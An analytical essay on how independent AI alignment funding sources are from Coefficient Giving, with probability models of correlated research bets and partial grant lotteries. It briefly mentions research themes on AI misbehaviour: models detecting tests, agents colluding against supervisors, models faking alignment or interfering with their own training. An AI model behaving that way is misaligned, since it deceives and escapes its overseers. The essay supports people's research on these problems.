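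Thinking Machines' $50,000 suits a small study better than an ambitious new agenda. It would pay for five experiments like the one Jason Gross first proposed to Coefficient, but only a twentieth of the verification project it grew into. Researchers can also use the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster, another option that no frontier developer controls.

Nvidia's $250 million of computing for UK research is worth 5,000 of Thinking Machines' largest grants. How much this helps alignment will depend on who allocates it and how many other fields want a share. Nvidia also sells chips to AI companies, so its support depends partly on how well the industry does. None of these sources of computing power can give researchers access to a closed model.

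Someone assessing a portfolio could ask each group which model it needs, at what level of access, and what it would do if the developer refused. An interpretability lab that could switch to an open-weight model and lose only a few months isn't very dependent on the developer. If one developer's refusal would stop three projects, the assessor should count that as a shared risk, even if the projects belong to different agendas and have different donors.

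## Testing whether government and other outside funders choose differently

Government agencies and foundations outside Coefficient's circle also pay for alignment research. They could fund good projects that Coefficient rejects, or fund the same projects as Coefficient for the same reasons. Three tests, one for each way that projects can fail together, can help show which is more likely.

We can ask three questions to test whether a scheme's money, reviewers and beliefs are independent of Coefficient's. Would the scheme keep paying if Coefficient's donors stopped giving? Would an applicant Coefficient rejected get a decision from people who had no part in that rejection? How much of the scheme's work would still be useful if a belief behind many of Coefficient's technical grants were wrong, such as the belief that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models?

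### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The sixteen backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and four companies that build or sell AI (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services). Coefficient is not a backer.

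The project therefore passes the money test, although it depends partly on the AI industry. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 21% of the total. Most of the other funders haven't published amounts, and Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Amazon and Anthropic had promised computing power. The money may also be hard to replace. UK AISI had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year is unlikely. It still expects to run other academic grants.

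UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI explains how it chose among them. Its researchers, called research sponsors, assessed short outlines and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then spent about three weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Sponsors couldn't sit on the panel because they might have favoured the teams they had helped.

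This separation came late in the process. The sponsors and the eligibility checks had already removed about 700 proposals before the panel and board rejected another 41, so around 94% of the rejections happened before anyone on the separate panel saw the application. UK AISI and Coefficient still have different staff, so an applicant Coefficient had rejected would probably have faced new judges. But some of the backers could also score applications in their own way, and JueYan Zhang manages one backer and advises another.

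Seven outside advisers guide the project's research focus, and UK AISI doesn't describe them as voting on grants. None of them is among the eight people who review for several private funders, but some have other connections. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, which is due to get about twice the Alignment Project's total budget from Coefficient. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, one of the project's grantees. UK AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage, so Bengio may have had no say over that grant.

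### How many grantees already had Coefficient's money?

Announcements by UK AISI, Stanford and a German research institute describe six of the 60 funded projects:

| Project | Researchers |
|---|---|
| A "Scientist AI" in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | LawZero |
| The economics of rules and incentives for AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues |
| A more predictable way to train models | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli |
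| A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI | Ben Van Roy |
| What data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari |
| Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping |

At least one of the six teams had already received money from Coefficient. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended that April. The true number may be higher, because the 2022 list covers only one of Coefficient's many rounds of grants. Six teams are also too few to estimate the share for all 60 projects with any precision. Even if they were a random sample, the share could be anywhere from about 2% to more than 60%, and they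 weren't random, because UK AISI chose three of them to illustrate the project's range.

Someone could do a full count by checking all 60 awards against Coefficient's grants database and Trace, Manifund's database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants. Neither would be enough alone, partly because Coefficient's database leaves out some of its largest grants. Applicants also had to declare any other funding for the same project, so UK AISI already has some of this information.

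Two funders backed Ganguli, but for different work. The 2022 grant was for interpretability, and the new one is for a training method that could succeed even if the interpretability work had led nowhere. This overlap should therefore count for less than one in which both funders paid for the same idea.

### Does the Alignment Project rest on different beliefs?

UK AISI tried to differ from existing funders, and said it had concentrated on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The winners include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project for seeking provable guarantees.

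If companies abandoned today's language models, the work on incentives and a general mathematical model of misalignment would keep most of their value. The research on whether models notice tests would probably lose more. The project therefore depends less on dangerous AI resembling current models than Coefficient's 2025 call does. But nearly all of the six still need an AI company to use the results. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI would be one of the companies deciding whether to adopt what those teams find.

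UK AISI also combines opinions differently from the private funders. An application had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. If an ordinary proposal had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would pass all five 59% of the time. An unfamiliar proposal with the same odds, except for a 60% chance on feasibility and on actionability, would pass all five 26% of the time. At SFF, one enthusiastic recommender could fund that proposal despite its weak points. A field with both kinds of funder is safer than a field with either one alone, because SFF is more likely to back one person's mistake and UK AISI is more likely to reject a brilliant but uneven project.

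### Resolution moves theorists to Coefficient's side

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, launched a nonprofit called Resolution with colleagues from AISI and the research group Timaeus. The founders from AISI came from the team that had run the Alignment Project. A month later Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

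Of this money, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution clearly fails the money test.

Resolution's beliefs are more distinctive. It argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental. It wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training will also do so on long tasks in the real world. One reason could be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if it runs for long enough on enough data. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then make real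 training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

Resolution plans to work on several kinds of theory because each could fill gaps in the others. For example, some researchers want to supervise very capable AI by having two models debate while a person judges. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy for both models. That result would help only if ordinary training led the models to this strategy, and learning theory could show whether it does.

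These bets could have gone to separate organisations. Resolution prefers a single organisation because small groups might exchange ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. Each research director will have a lot of freedom over hiring and direction, but all report to Irving. They also depend on one funder and, because Resolution plans to automate much of its research, on AI companies' willingness to share their best models.

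Whether merging is a good trade depends on how likely the whole organisation is to fail. Suppose five separate groups each have an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they merge and the new organisation has a 10% chance of collapsing, working together must raise each bet's chance of success from 20% to about 24% to keep the overall chance at 67%. If the chance of collapse is 30%, the required figure is about 48%. Closer collaboration could plausibly achieve the smaller improvement, but the larger one seems hard to achieve.

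The case also means that UK AISI now adds less diversity. In 2025 its interest in theory set it apart from Coefficient, whose call that year set a high bar for entirely new approaches. Coefficient now pays some of the same people to pursue similar ideas, so the two funders' support for theory no longer counts as two separate judgements. Even so, an outside funder may do the most good this way, by showing that a neglected field has capable leaders whom a richer funder can then support.

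Resolution will also make some grants of its own, from a small budget for outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. A theorist whom the Alignment Project rejected could apply to Resolution and meet some of the same people who ran the Alignment Project, who would now be spending Coefficient's money.

### AI Forge

The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge in June 2026. It pays university teams to work on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and resistance to attack. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helps run it. The programme easily passes the money test, although the companies that supply models and computing power could still influence what the teams can do.

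Applicants also face different judges. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public guide, describes a Governing Council that chooses which teams may present their ideas and then picks the winners. The guide names thirteen government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, but not the council's members. A nonprofit called Riverside Research handles the paperwork. Projects last twelve months, and the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, so AI Forge would need 24 projects of that size to match the Alignment Project's funding. The guide lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet, so there are no choices to compare with Coefficient's.

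The belief test gives a mixed result. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) starts from the view that companies neglect some safety problems because solving them doesn't pay quickly. One challenge is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without looking inside the model. Another is to build a secure environment for AI agents on the assumption that their goals may differ from their operators'. Most of these problems would be familiar to Coefficient's technical staff, and much of the list is based on the assumption that future AI will look like today's agents.

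The main difference is that a defence ministry can refuse to buy systems that lack a new safety method, whereas a philanthropist can only hope that companies adopt it. If AI companies lost interest in safety but still wanted military contracts, work from AI Forge might keep more of its value than similar work that Coefficient funds.

However, the companies helped write the list. Eight frontier developers and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies attended the January 2026 workshop where participants agreed on the challenges. DARPA tells companies that taking part will let them help shape how people verify future AI systems. If all eight overlooked a problem, or preferred not to mention it, the universities may never hear about it.

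DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges, down from the original fifteen, and a new theme, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Frequent revisions could help the programme recover from a bad judgement faster than one with a five-year plan, but they could also discourage universities from starting projects that take longer than a year.

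AI Forge limits each university to one application per round. If an interpretability group and a verification group at the same university both apply, the reviewers assess only the first valid application received. This spreads the money among universities, but it makes groups with different agendas at the same university compete.

### Mathematical guarantees and groups of agents

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme differs most clearly from Coefficient in its underlying assumptions. The programme funds work on mathematical guarantees, which depend on people being able to describe precisely what a safe system must do. Interpretability doesn't need such a description, so an interpretability lab would lose little if nobody could write one, while ARIA's programme would lose most of its value. The reverse would be true if researchers never learned to read a model's internals.

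The British government funds ARIA, so this money also comes from outside the field's usual funders. But a programme that makes the field more diverse can still depend heavily on one organisation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a machine-learning organisation to do a large part of the work. A poor choice of organisation could hold back the programme even if its central idea is right.

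In a joint 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org offered up to $10 million for work on a danger that research on single models could miss. Two AI agents might each behave well alone but cause harm together, for instance by colluding against the people who supervise them. Grants were for up to $1 million over one or two years. The call closed in August, and Manifund had found no announcement of winners by November.

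The belief behind this call is fairly unusual, though Macroscopic also supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems. If the worst accidents come from groups of agents, tools that inspect one model at a time could work as intended and still miss them. The reviewers' independence is harder to judge, because the five funders could each form a separate opinion or decide through one committee.

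A government programme may still draw on the same private funders. In 2023 NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for university research on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. NSF ran the competition, so new reviewers probably assessed the applications. But counting those grants as purely public would have overstated a portfolio's protection against a fall in Moskovitz's wealth.

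### Private funders with other roots

Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academics. It has chosen 48 projects in two rounds, one on the science of AI safety and one on models that use extra computing power while they answer. Its wider AI programme also tries to speed up AI progress, which few of the other safety funders would do. But its advisory board includes a former Coefficient program director, and it is running an interpretability competition with David Bau of Northeastern University, who appears with Ganguli on a 2022 list of Open Philanthropy grantees.

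The GTR AI Safety Fund began in September 2026, when the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Individuals can apply at any stage of their careers. The fund looks for promising people instead of setting research topics, so the beliefs behind its grants will be hard to test until it has made more of them. Apollo Research, an early grantee of the fund's parent foundation, also has a grant from an industry-backed fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

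Astralis, with its many donors and its own staff, does well on all three tests, but the grantees it names work on law, international governance and building up AI safety in Singapore. It makes AI safety as a whole less dependent on Coefficient, but does little for technical alignment research.

The table compares each scheme with Coefficient. The entries are judgements, and several could change once the schemes publish more of their grants.

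| Scheme | Separate money? | Different reviewers? | Different beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Yes, but partly from AI companies | Mostly | Partly |
| AI Forge | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Safeguarded AI | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Multi-agent call | Yes, but partly from Google | Unclear | Mostly |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Partly | Probably | Partly |
| Resolution | No | Partly | Mostly |
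| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Yes | Probably | Too early to tell |
| Astralis | Yes | Yes | Yes, but about policy |

### Biases that outside funders may share

Funders that are independent of Coefficient can still depend on one another. ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, and ARIA and Schmidt both contribute to the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. If ARIA's budget fell, or if its managers and Schmidt's both lost interest in alignment, several apparently separate schemes could shrink together.

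Safeguarded AI, Resolution and part of the Alignment Project are also all based on the hope that mathematical guarantees will improve on experiments alone. That hope would be mistaken for all three if guarantees proved under simplified conditions turned out to have little bearing on real AI systems. The three schemes still make the field less dependent on experiments with current models, but they add less variety than they would if they were based on different hopes.

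Almost all of these funders favour short projects. The Alignment Project generally recommends 6 to 24 months, AI Forge allows 12, and the multi-agent call allows one or two years. Coefficient's 2025 call had nearly the same limits. A researcher who needs five years to develop a theory could face the same objection from all four. GTR is an exception because it will also pay for several years of building an organisation.

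Public schemes are also hard to get funding from without a job at a recognised institution. The Alignment Project requires lead researchers to have an employment contract, which excludes most PhD students from leading a project. AI Forge accepts only American universities and military academies, and its project leads must be citizens or permanent residents. A logician employed by a Polish university could therefore lead an Alignment Project grant but would be ineligible for AI Forge. An independent researcher would have to rely mostly on private funders, many of which belong to the network that the public schemes were supposed to balance.

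Academic reviewers may also penalise untried ideas, as they seem to in medicine. State funders have political reasons to make similar choices. AI Forge's original three themes come from a single sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan, so different wording could have led more than a hundred universities to work on other topics. A defence agency is also unlikely to pay for research on how to stop its own government from misusing AI. SFF's Freedom Track is more likely to fund that work, which is a reason to keep private funders even if public budgets grow.

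UK AISI could measure how much its choices differ from Coefficient's. With the applicants' permission, it could give Coefficient's program officers the 101 shortlisted proposals without revealing the results, and ask them to pick 60. Two sets of 60 chosen at random would share about 36 projects. If the officers picked 55 of the same projects as UK AISI, the Alignment Project would be adding money but little new judgement at that stage. Repeating the test on a random sample of the roughly 700 earlier rejections would be even more informative, because UK AISI's own researchers had the most influence over those decisions.

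## Estimating how many independent bets there are

Ten alignment agendas that share a donor, a reviewer or a belief are worth fewer than ten separate bets. How many fewer depends on r, the average correlation between pairs of agendas. If r is 0, one agenda's success tells us nothing about another's chances. If r is 1, they all succeed or fail together. The effective number of independent bets in a set of n is:

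n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the same idea as the effective number of funders, but it measures shared risk instead of shares of money.

If each bet's result has a variance of 1, the average of k independent bets has a variance of 1/k, and the average of n correlated bets has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal and solving for k gives the formula. As n grows, the effective number of independent bets approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. When r is 0.25, for example, a funder never has the equivalent of more than four independent bets, however many agendas it backs.

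Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed experts whose errors are related and found that these upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit them with this formula for the number of independent experts that a correlated group is equivalent to. Extending it to research agendas gives only a rough estimate, because agendas differ in size and chances of success.

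### Ten agendas that need the same assumption

Suppose ten agendas each have a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Now suppose all ten agendas can succeed only if dangerous AI resembles today's language models, and there is a 50% chance that it will. If it does, each agenda has a 40% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall, so assessing them one at a time would show no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%.

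Any two of the agendas both succeed 8% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 4% if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 0.04, by the variance of one agenda's result, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives an r of 0.25. The ten agendas are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ 3.25, or about three, independent ones.

Replacing two of the ten agendas with two that also have a 20% chance of success, but don't need the assumption, raises the chance of at least one success to about 67%. Less promising replacements also help. If they have a 10% chance each, the figure is 59%, and even at 1% each it is slightly higher than with the original two. The other eight agendas are already almost certain to produce a success if the assumption is true, so two more of the same kind add very little.

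This reasoning assumes that one success is enough, but Resolution expects its different kinds of theory to fill gaps in each other. If alignment needed two particular agendas to both succeed, the shared assumption would help by raising the chance of that from 4% to 8%.

Portfolios with the same r can also have very different prospects. Suppose there's a 20% chance that alignment is easy. Each agenda has a 60% chance of success if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each agenda's overall chance is still 20% and r is still 0.25, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now 72%. A false assumption that ruins every agenda is much worse than one that only makes them all harder, so besides estimating r, it's worth asking how much of each agenda would survive if a shared assumption were false.

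### What r might be for alignment

Nobody has measured r for alignment agendas. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no earlier work devoted to whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They point out that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

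Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three techniques that train a model on feedback from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor shared five of these failure conditions, including sudden jumps in AI capability and models that pretend to be aligned early in training. Two other techniques overlapped much less: debate between two models, and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only failure condition they clearly shared was that a model might generalise from its training in a dangerous way, which threatened six of the seven techniques.

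That is useful for finding shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, so it can't give a value for r. The next table shows how much the answer depends on r. As in the example, each agenda has a 20% overall chance of success, and all of them fail if the shared assumption is false.

| r | Chance the assumption is true | Ten agendas are worth | A hundred are worth | At least one of ten succeeds |
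|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 33% |

The same calculation can compare different kinds of dependence. If ten agendas share a donor who has a 90% chance of continuing to pay, r is 0.03 and the ten count as about eight independent bets. If they all need AI companies to act on their results, and this is 60% likely, r is 0.17 and they count as about four. If they also need dangerous AI to resemble today's models, and this is 70% likely, r rises to 0.35 and they count as about 2.4. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that shared beliefs usually matter more than shared money. A donor would have to be quite unreliable to reduce the count as much as a doubtful assumption does, and another donor might replace them.

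Vaccine development offers a comparison with numbers that experts helped to choose. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) modelled which COVID-19 vaccines a government should pay for before knowing which would work. A vaccine succeeded only if it avoided problems at four levels: the virus, the type of technology, the subtype, and the individual vaccine. For established technologies in late trials, the paper put the chances of avoiding problems at each level at 90%, 80%, 80% and 50%, respectively. These figures imply that the successes of two vaccines correlate at an r of about 0.04 if they are of different types, 0.16 if they share only a type, and 0.30 if they also share a subtype.

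Alignment agendas could have a similar structure. Two labs using the same interpretability method resemble two vaccines of the same subtype, while an interpretability lab and a verification group resemble vaccines of different types. But the vaccine model's low correlation between types depends on a 90% chance that a vaccine is possible at all. It's hard to be that confident that AI companies will use alignment research, or that it will apply to the systems they eventually build. An r between 0.1 and 0.35 therefore seems plausible for ten agendas that mostly study current models, which would make them worth roughly two to five independent bets. This range is a guess, and a portfolio with more work that doesn't depend on current models, such as general theory, could be worth more.

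Several vaccines succeeded, including some based on a technology that regulators had never approved. Ahuja and colleagues said that this might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated either the chances of success or the correlation. A good result from one portfolio isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and alignment funders will have the same problem.

One way to improve the guess is to ask several researchers how likely one agenda is to succeed, and how likely it would be if they learned that another had succeeded. If the answer rises from 20% to 40%, r is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.25. Researchers could also estimate r directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which direct estimates of correlation varied less than estimates from other methods, and averaging one person's answers from several methods could also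 help.

But experts can only report connections they know about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, treating them as independent evidence would make people far too confident. A group of results can also depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so an average over pairs could miss the connection. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every result that depended on it being unable to do so would become unreliable at once.

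Bowkis and colleagues also expect research by AI systems to be more correlated than research by people, because copies of a model share training data and weights. If an interpretability lab and a theory group both give most of their work to the same model, r could rise even if their ideas remain as different as before.

### What more reviewers and more funders can correct

The formula also applies to the reviewers who choose the agendas. A reviewer's score has four parts:

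score = true quality + the field's bias + the reviewer's own bias + noise

Suppose a verification proposal deserves 8 out of 10 but gets 5.5. Everyone in the field undervalues such work by a point, and this reviewer takes off another point because they prefer quick experiments and half a point because it's late in the day. The table shows which of these errors would average out.

| Part of the error | One reviewer scores more proposals | One funder adds reviewers | More funders, each with its own reviewers |
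|---|---|---|---|
| The field's bias | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The reviewer's own bias | Remains | Averages out | Averages out |
| Noise | Averages out | Averages out | Averages out |

Suppose the field's shared bias has a variance of 1, reviewers' own biases have a variance of 1, and noise has a variance of 2. The shared bias is then a quarter of the total variance, so two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.25. Nine reviewers are equivalent to three independent ones, and adding more can never bring the equivalent above four. If five funders all rely on scores from the same three reviewers, together they have the equivalent of two independent opinions. If each funder finds its own three, the fifteen reviewers are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. Only people who don't share the field's bias can raise the limit, and they may have other biases.

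Reviewers' judgments can be highly correlated without their errors being correlated. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies of medicine, economics and sport found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. Using these figures as r would be wrong, because perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 and no errors.

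In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree largely because the facts they see support the same conclusion. If applicants with famous leaders also tend to have polished plans and warm references, a reviewer who cares most about plans and one who cares most about references will choose similar projects. A funder that wants independent opinions may therefore need reviewers who look for different evidence, not just ones with different priorities.

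Low agreement among grant reviewers limits how much their errors can overlap. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.25, true quality and the field's bias together explain a quarter of the variation, so the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.25. This limit can fail if the field undervalues its best work, because quality and bias then partly cancel out and the bias could be larger than the low agreement suggests. Even reviewers with unrelated errors could choose agendas that all depend on the same assumption if most of the proposals they receive depend on it.

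### One funder that hedges, or many that agree

There is a good argument that concentrated funding can produce more independent bets. Suppose five funders can each pay for two agendas, and all of them slightly prefer agendas that need the shared assumption. If they coordinate only to avoid paying for the same work twice, they will fund ten such agendas, with a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. A single funder with the same preferences and all the money could notice the overlap, move two of the ten grants to agendas that don't need the assumption, and raise the chance to 67%.

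The US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, hedged in this way. According to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021), it sought two vaccines based on each of four technologies, partly in case some proved unsafe or ineffective. If we use the correlations for established technologies in late trials, eight vaccines spread like this are worth about 5.6 independent ones, compared with 3.8 if all eight used one technology. But Ahuja and colleagues note that the world didn't need a central buyer to diversify, because countries could buy vaccines from one another.

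Economic theory gives some support to central planning. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled two research teams competing for a winner-take-all prize. When one team tries something unusual, the other becomes more likely to succeed if the first fails. Society benefits from this insurance, but the first team gets nothing for it, so the teams choose projects that are too similar.

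The result depends on whether unusual projects take more resources than ordinary ones. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither society nor competing firms prefer correlated projects for their own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that if unusual projects take no more resources, both teams would choose projects as different from each other as possible. In alignment, unusual projects probably do take more, because an officer has to learn an unfamiliar subject and may struggle to find people who can do the work.

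*The road not taken*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to having many funders. In its model, a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, while stronger competition reduces duplication and increases variety. All three models are about firms that profit from winning. A philanthropist doesn't lose money when somebody else's grantee succeeds, so alignment funders have less reason to copy each other, provided they can see what the others are funding.

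A central funder can hedge only against mistakes it can imagine making. Operation Warp Speed's managers knew which technology each vaccine used, so they could fund several. The assumptions behind an alignment agenda are harder to list, and a grant officer who is certain that one of them is true has no reason to pay for alternatives. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of taking a neglected approach seriously. If they form their opinions independently, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. If they all follow the same adviser, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single funder.

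Many funders therefore protect better than one against assumptions nobody has noticed, as long as they think differently from each other. A single funder is better at spreading its bets across known assumptions if it is willing to back approaches its own staff consider less promising.

Coefficient Giving has enough money to hedge on its own. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training, slightly more than it did in all of 2025. Its donors seem willing to accept failures. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that a portfolio with one historic success would be extraordinary even if other bets failed. But accepting failures only hedges the portfolio if the bets would fail for different reasons. Coefficient's large grant for theory at Resolution looks like a hedge against the chance that experiments alone won't be enough.

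## Spreading the decision by lottery, single-reviewer votes and delegated budgets

A funder can't hedge against a mistake it hasn't noticed, but it can make fewer of its grants depend on the same judgement. It could draw lots among proposals that pass a basic check, let one reviewer overrule a panel, or give other people part of its budget to spend as they see fit.

### How a partial lottery works

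In a partial lottery, reviewers screen proposals for quality and the funder picks at random among those that pass or lie near the cut-off. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 over two years for unconventional health research. Its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) set out the procedure. Applicants leave their names out of the proposal, and three members of a committee of about twelve check it. Each decides, without scoring it, whether the idea could transform its field, the plan is viable, and the work is likely to advance Māori health. The proposal enters the draw if a majority agrees that it meets all three criteria. The council puts the proposals in the draw in random order and offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out.

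This screen is more open to new ideas than most. Reviewers should expect a transformative proposal to be "untested and lacking supporting data". In 2026 the council also dropped the meeting where reviewers discussed proposals they disagreed about, so a persuasive critic can no longer win over colleagues there. But the council withdraws proposals on excluded topics before any draw, and it considers government priorities in its final decisions. The lottery can't correct a mistake at either step.

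The Swiss method uses chance only near the cut-off. Wang reports that Heyard and colleagues reanalysed scores from Swiss proposals and found the ranking near the cut-off too uncertain to justify a sharp line. Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals. It might fund 12 clearly above the line, reject 75 clearly below it, and draw lots for the last 8 grants among the 13 in between.

The University of Leeds tried something similar with money for improving research culture. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report that pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Six applications passed on every question and got funded, 14 failed, and six that missed one question went into a draw for a single grant. The university also funded five follow-up projects without a draw, so chance decided only one of its 12 grants. It had planned to repeat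 the draw if the result favoured a privileged group. That precaution is understandable, but it put the funder's judgement back into the process.

### What the screening leaves in place

A lottery among proposals that pass a screen stops reviewers' preferences from affecting which of them win, but it doesn't correct bias in the screen itself. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 18. Twenty of them take an unfamiliar approach and are as good on average as the other 80, but every reviewer marks them down by the same amount. As a result, 60% of the familiar proposals pass the screen and only 30% of the unfamiliar ones do. The draw is among 48 familiar proposals and 6 unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar ones win 2 of the 18 grants on average, compared with 3.6 if both groups had passed at the same rate.

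Ranking would have funded fewer unfamiliar proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, giving the 18 grants to the highest scorers would fund only about 1.1 of them, because a penalty matters more when the passing score is higher. Lowering the passing score until 90% of the familiar proposals pass would raise the figure to 2.9, but it would also let in more weak projects.

When several funders use lotteries, a good project can get several chances. If five funders each hold a separate draw in which a third of the entrants win, a project that enters all five has an 87% chance of at least one grant. But if all five funders screen applicants before the draws and reject a project for the same reason, it has no chance of a grant from any of them.

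Most applicants might never reach a lottery if reviewers screen applications first. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, finished giving $1 million to AI safety projects. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and it funded 33, according to Manifund. Drawing the 33 grants by lot from the 91 would have given each a 36% chance, but the reviewers would already have excluded the other 84% of applications.

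### The British Academy's trial

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has the largest set of results. It introduced a lottery in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 and later extended the trial to 2028. Reviewers judge only whether an application is good enough, and the ones that pass, usually about 60%, enter the draw. In the 2025–26 awards, 244 of more than 1,200 applicants won, a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed, roughly one in three of those in the draw got a grant.

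The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) compares the scheme before and after the change:

| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in a round | about 600 | over 1,100 |
| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
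| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards to independent scholars or outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

The lottery probably caused much of the growth in applications. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and found that about 500 more people a year applied after the switch. The increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

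Most of the change in who won seems to come from a change in who applied. Before the lottery, Asian researchers' share of awards was 85% of their share of applications. If that ratio had stayed the same, their share of awards would have risen from 11% to about 16% as their share of applications rose to 19%. It actually rose to 17%. Since the draw ignores ethnicity, the gap between 19% of applications and 17% of awards must come from screening, luck or rounding.

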